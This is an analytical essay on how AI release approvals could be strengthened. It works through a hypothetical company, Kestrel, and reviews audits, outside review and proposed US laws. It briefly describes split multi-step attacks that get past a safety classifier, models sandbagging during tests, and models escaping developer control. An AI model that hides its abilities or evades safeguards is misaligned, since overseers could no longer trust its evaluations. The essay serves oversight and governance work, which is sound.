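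On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the company free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

A pause on general release does not by itself stop Anthropic's staff from using the new models. The company had told Axios a week earlier that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk. Under the policy, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public. Employees may have been working with the model for weeks before that analysis appears.

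## Testing a release approval against the five conditions

Suppose a company called Kestrel plans to release an AI model, Kestrel 5, on a Tuesday. The model is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps engineers repair them but could also help criminals break into a hospital's computers. Its main safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads each request and blocks any that looks like an attack. At nine in the morning on the Friday before the launch, Kestrel's safety officer receives a 300-page file arguing that the model is safe to release with the classifier running. She signs the approval at four that afternoon.

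The checks suggested for Kestrel borrow from courts, hospitals and engineering, except where a named AI proposal is the source.

### Which product she approved

Over the weekend, customers with early access complain that the classifier blocks ordinary security work, so an engineer makes it less sensitive. On Tuesday Kestrel launches the product with the safety officer's genuine signature on file, although she never approved this version.

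The approval has to identify the exact version of the model, the classifier's version and settings, the tools the model can use, and the customers who will get it. Kestrel could record the model's version by storing a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. But the hash alone would not reveal the problem, because the engineer changed only the classifier and the hash would still match on Tuesday.

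The approval also has to specify which changes cancel it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, offers a starting point. The developer repeats its full risk assessment before release and after any material change to the model's capabilities, tendencies or configuration, to what the model can access, or to the assumptions behind accepting the risk. It runs lighter tests at other points, such as before giving the model new tools. Kestrel's weekend change weakened an assumption behind the approval, so it should trigger a new assessment if somebody judges it "material". Somebody other than the engineer should judge that, because the engineer made the change and had customers waiting.

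Definitions in proposed laws would not settle the matter. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the total includes the original training run and any later substantial modification. This stops a developer from staying under the limit by splitting training into stages. But turning down a classifier takes almost no computation and can make a model more dangerous than a month of extra training would.

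If every change cancelled the approval, a product that changes twenty times a week would need twenty signatures a week, and the safety officer would soon stop reading what she signed. She could instead approve a range of changes. For example, engineers could adjust the classifier freely as long as it blocked at least 98% of a fixed set of attacks, and an automatic test would stop any change that lowered the rate below that.

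### What the file leaves out

The team that built Kestrel 5 also wrote the file. They know the model best, and they want to release it. In their summary on page 2, they report that the classifier blocked 99% of attack requests. A table on page 240 shows that testers who split an attack into small, innocent-looking steps got past it in 3 of 20 attempts. Both figures are accurate. They differ because nearly all the tests behind the 99% figure used single requests. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate of the split attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

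One of the testers thinks this is a reason to delay the launch. If the authors summarise her objection, they may write only that "some limitations remain in multi-step settings". Kestrel should attach the objection in her own words, next to the team's reply. Anthropic already sends staff comments to its approvers along with its risk reports. A file with no dissent is harder to interpret, because the team may have agreed or may have been afraid to speak. The safety officer could privately ask a few testers what the best reason not to release the model is, which is an easier question to answer than whether they object.

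She also needs to know which evidence came from AI systems. Kestrel's agents ran 20,000 test conversations, and another AI model graded them. This was reasonable because a person spending five minutes on each conversation would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. Kestrel's staff read only the 40 conversations that the grader flagged as dangerous, so no person read the other 19,960.

If staff now read 300 of the unflagged conversations at random and find nothing wrong, up to about 1% of all unflagged conversations could still be dangerous. That would be roughly 200, five times as many as the grader found. Kestrel could measure how often the grader misses a problem by mixing in conversations that experts already know to be dangerous and counting how many the grader flags.

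The grader may also share weaknesses with the model it grades. If it is an earlier version of Kestrel 5, both may fail to recognise the same kind of attack. A capable model might also hide its abilities during tests, which is known as sandbagging. Even a perfect grader would then be accurately reporting misleading behaviour. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand "why they're doing what they're doing".

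An approver can't solve that problem by reading more carefully, but she can insist that the file label AI-produced results, state the grader's known error rate and give her access to the raw conversations.

### Ten hours of reading in seven

At two minutes a page, a 300-page file takes ten hours to read. The safety officer had seven hours. Reading from the start without a break, she would have reached page 210, before the table about split attacks on page 240.

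She may not need to read every page, and someone who reads all 300 may still miss the point. A better check, similar to the teach-back that clinicians use with patients, is to have her answer three questions in writing before she signs:

1. What is the most likely way for this release to cause serious harm?
2. Which evidence in the file do you trust least?
3. What result would have made you refuse?

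If she replies that criminals might misuse the model but the classifier blocks 99% of attacks, she has understood the summary. A better answer would be that criminals could split an attack into steps, that Kestrel tested this only 20 times, and that she would refuse if the classifier let through more than 1% in a larger test. In giving this answer, she would also see that she shouldn't sign yet.

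Her staff could prepare good answers for her, so somebody outside the release team should ask a follow-up question, such as what she would expect if the attacker wrote in Korean. Kestrel should also keep the answers so that, if split attacks cause trouble in June, an investigator can see whether she had considered them in March.

Kestrel could also test her with a drill, using a copy of an old file with ten planted defects. One table might contain results from an earlier version of the model, and another might leave out the failed attempts. If she finds four of the ten, her estimated detection rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. If a colleague finds seven, the difference could easily be due to chance.

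More drills would narrow the range. Finding 16 of 40 defects would also give an estimate of 40%, but with an interval of about 25% to 57%. At ten hours each, the four drills would take a full working week of a senior person's time. A single drill is better at exposing very poor checking, since someone who finds none of the ten defects probably has a true rate below about 31%.

### A launch date, shares and a rival

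The safety officer is under pressure to approve the release, though nobody has threatened her. Kestrel has booked a hall for Tuesday's launch, a rival will probably release a similar model on Thursday, and she owns Kestrel shares worth $10 million. If a two-month delay cut the company's value by 3%, refusing would cost her $300,000 on paper.

Her approval is still voluntary by the standard of personal consent. She could refuse and keep her job, and people regularly make free choices with money at stake. Official approval should meet a higher standard, because she is judging a risk to other people. A judge who owned $10 million of shares in a company could not properly hear its case, even if nobody had pressured him.

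Kestrel could reduce this conflict by paying her a fixed salary without shares, and by announcing no launch date until she has decided. It could also set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. In practice, companies' limits are vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Just before a launch, an approver can sincerely persuade herself that a risk is "acceptable", but a numerical limit such as 1% makes this harder.

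Competition can weaken the standard even if everyone is honest. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors. Kestrel might release its model because a rival's is about as dangerous, and the rival might release its own for the same reason. Each model adds little risk compared with the other, but the public faces the combined risk of both.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a legislative proposal that would require executives to sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. Each company would also have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. Perjury law punishes people who knowingly lie, so it would do little about a safety officer who never reached page 240 and sincerely certified that the model was safe. Reporting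 to the board seems more useful, because she could turn to it if the chief executive wanted her to sign.

### If she says no

If she refuses on Friday afternoon, the chief executive could overrule her or ask her deputy to sign. He could also call Tuesday's launch a "research preview", open it to two million people and argue that the company's policy covers only full releases.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these moves a developer's policy allows. Stelling and colleagues report that most of the twelve policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. A safety officer who has to work out on Friday evening whether her refusal is binding is in a weak position. The study assessed the documents, not company practice, and some developers have since revised their policies.

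Kestrel's policy should define a release by how many people outside the company get access, whatever the company calls it. It should also say who can overrule a refusal, and require that person to send the board the reasons for the refusal and a written reply before the launch. The launch could still go ahead, but the board would know about the disagreement first.

Her refusal matters most if it is the last chance to stop the model. If customers use Kestrel 5 on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off on Wednesday. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and no later refusal will have much effect.

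### Auditors and challengers inside the company

Someone whose job was to look for these faults could find many of them. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose adapting internal audit, which is already standard in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors work within a company but report directly to its board. At an AI developer, they could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the governance of decisions, including release approvals and the power to override them.

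At Kestrel, governance auditors could compare the product the safety officer approved with the one customers received, and find the weekend change. The audit would need few AI specialists. Gomez and colleagues rate such audits as cheap, unlikely to delay releases and slow to go out of date. They rate audits of the models as the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but also as expensive, disruptive and quickly outdated. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit of one model would fall about three releases behind, while an annual audit of the approval procedure could still be useful.

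An internal auditor still depends on the company for her salary, and if she finds a serious problem she may be as reluctant to disrupt a launch as the safety officer was. The paper favors an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, which adds expertise and gives the board a second opinion from people with less to lose. In the 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, so even a basic version would be an improvement for many of them.

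A designated challenger works before the decision instead of after it. Stelling and colleagues assess advisory and challenge functions as part of a developer's risk governance. Kestrel could apply the idea by giving two engineers a week and full access to the test data to write the best case against release. They should come from outside the release team and report to the board.

The usual objection to appointing an official critic is that people may discount what she says because they know she is playing a part. This applies mostly if she only gives a speech at the approval meeting. She is harder to dismiss if she runs 200 split attacks and 30 of them get through. New tests can also reveal problems that the approval file omits, whereas additional approvers who rely on the same file will lack the same information.

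### Reviewers from outside

Outside reviewers have less reason to defend a launch, but they can protect the public only if they report before the decision. Kestrel's safety officer could have used a review on Thursday; one that arrives in April is too late for that decision, though it may improve the next release.

Developers can reasonably object to the delay, because a three-week review would take up 19% of a 110-day release cycle. Much of the review could run while the developer finishes its own tests, but the reviewers must see the final version, or the released product will again differ from the one they approved. They might spend most of the three weeks on a near-final version and the last three days checking what has changed in the final one.

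Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. That wait would apply to research inside the company, not to public release, but ten hours of reading is a small demand by comparison. An approver could read a 300-page file in two of the 14 days and spend the rest questioning it.

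Another objection is that reviewers who can see a model's weights or the details of an attack could leak them or have them stolen. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access, time limits, and "clean rooms", which are controlled environments for viewing sensitive material. These measures answer most of the objection for a release review, because a reviewer can check whether the classifier stops split attacks without copying the model. They do less to help the public judge the result, because a reviewer bound by secrecy may be able to say only that she is satisfied.

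CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House accord promised to set up in-house teams and appoint outside auditors to oversee the safety of their models by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. If they spent that month helping to write the standards, they would be auditing their own work.

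Reviewers are likely to tick boxes if they have no firm standard to test against. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a blueprint for federal rules on the grounds that its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

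This is a strong argument against certifying a model as "safe", but a weaker one against review, because a competent reviewer can detect Kestrel's worst mistakes with existing methods. She can check which classifier settings went live, whether the summary hides a bad result and whether anyone objected. She should report those findings separately from any opinion about whether the model is safe.

### Vetting by the government

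Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that voluntary review is too fragile because developers can walk away from it. He wants every frontier release to require a prior decision by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models, or by government-licensed private verifiers. As an example of what happens without such a process, he cites the government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. The government acted after another company reported getting around the model's safeguards, not after a systematic evaluation. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

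Several proposals were circulating by early December 2026, and they differ most in what happens if nobody makes a decision.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | How the government can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | It withholds the approval that every covered release needs |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary blocks a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
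| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations, but can go ahead if the review is late |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department asks a federal judge to halt the model |

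The MONITOR Act would require Kestrel to satisfy the government before releasing its model, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to satisfy a judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the judge could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Three successful split attacks out of 20 show that Kestrel's classifier lets some attacks through, but they hardly prove that a billion-dollar attack is coming. The government would face a demand for proof similar to the one Thiokol's engineers faced the night before Challenger flew.

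Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, complains that the draft arguably makes a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. He has a point, because the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would probably rule out another order like the one against Fable. However, a judge would expect evidence and normally give reasons, both of which the Fable order lacked. The draft would therefore protect developers well from politically motivated orders, but would do much less to protect the public from a model whose classifier lets through what it should block.

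A licensing rule has the opposite weakness, because a slow or hostile agency can block a safe model by doing nothing. The American AI Security Act addresses this with a deadline. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more, after which the developer could release it even if the evaluation was unfinished. This is fair to developers if the agency has enough staff. If developers submit twelve models in a year and the agency can review only six, the other six could be released without a completed review. A government that dislikes regulation could cause the same problem by cutting the agency's budget.

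All of these schemes therefore depend on money and expertise. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment and asks for at least $100 million a year. Private verifiers could add capacity, but he warns that they could become rubber stamps if designed poorly, because the developers they audit would pay them. Josh Gottheimer, the congressman behind the American AI Security Act, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

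The government could partly remedy the verifiers' conflict of interest by assigning each verifier to a developer and collecting the fee itself. Kestrel could then no longer reward a lenient verifier with next year's contract. Experts would still be scarce, so it makes sense to reserve full reviews for models that reach new levels of danger and to spend an afternoon on a minor update.

Congress may also act too slowly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills it compares, but notes that most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. At a pace of one release every 110 days, there would be about five releases in that time. The Act's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once.

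### People who never signed

If every check worked, Kestrel's approval would show that a well-informed and independent person judged the risk acceptable, but not that the people exposed to the risk had accepted it. If a criminal uses Kestrel 5 to shut down a hospital, the patients there will never have used the model or heard of the safety officer. Kestrel's customers accepted its terms of service, but they could not accept the risk on those patients' behalf.

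Kestrel could not fix this by asking everyone. Millions of people would have to understand the file, and any one of them could block the release by refusing. Ordinary medical consent avoids this problem because one patient's refusal usually affects only her own treatment.

The case for public authorisation starts from this difference:

1. Someone who exposes others to a serious risk needs their consent, or permission from an authority that answers to them.
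2. Some frontier releases expose the public to such a risk, and developers cannot ask each person for consent.
3. A developer's officers answer to its board and owners, not to the public.

Therefore such a release needs permission from a public authority.

Some current proposals reflect this view. Jayapal's framework would require a company to obtain a public charter before operating and federal approval before releasing a high-risk system. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would require government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, broadly meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. Public authorisation has to include the option of a ban, because otherwise the public could set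 conditions but not refuse.

The opposing view is that accountable delegation is enough. Drivers don't approve the bridges they cross or elect the engineers who certify them, but the public, through its legislature, sets the standards, decides who may certify and holds engineers accountable for mistakes. On this view, the first premise is correct, but a general law can supply the permission. A separate public decision on every release would be slow and give officials more chances to help their friends.

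Amodei's proposals combine both positions. He would let companies build and release models, but would require independent tests and let the government block a model that failed. InfoCom reports that companies would also remain liable for harm under civil law, even if they had followed the new rules. A safety certificate would therefore not protect them in the way the solicitor's letter protected banks.

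Delegation works well for bridges partly because engineers know a great deal about why bridges fall and one failure has limited effects. Neither is clearly true of the most capable AI models. Liability is also limited by what the company is worth. If Kestrel is worth $50 billion and its model causes $200 billion of damage, the victims can recover at most a quarter of their losses from the company, not counting insurance. A company in that position has much less reason to be careful than one that would have to pay in full.

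Delegation also requires someone to have delegated the decision. A company that writes its own policy, chooses its own approver and signs a voluntary accord has received no authority from the people at risk. Elections do not give it that authority either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. That is a good reason for Congress to act, but because the question combined AI with data centres, some of those voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills rather than AI.

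Accountable delegation seems sufficient for a release whose worst plausible harm the developer could repair or pay for, provided a law sets the standard. The case for prior public permission is much stronger for a model that could plausibly kill thousands of people, or that nobody could withdraw after release, because neither a lawsuit nor a later election could undo the mistake. Permission from the US government would still be incomplete, because that government answers to American voters and a criminal could use Kestrel 5 against a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Ohio.

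A public authority would also have to give its permission through an official, probably by having her sign a document. She would have a better claim than Kestrel's safety officer to decide for the public. But if she received the same file at nine on Friday and her minister wanted an answer by four, she would not have read as far as page 240 by then either.
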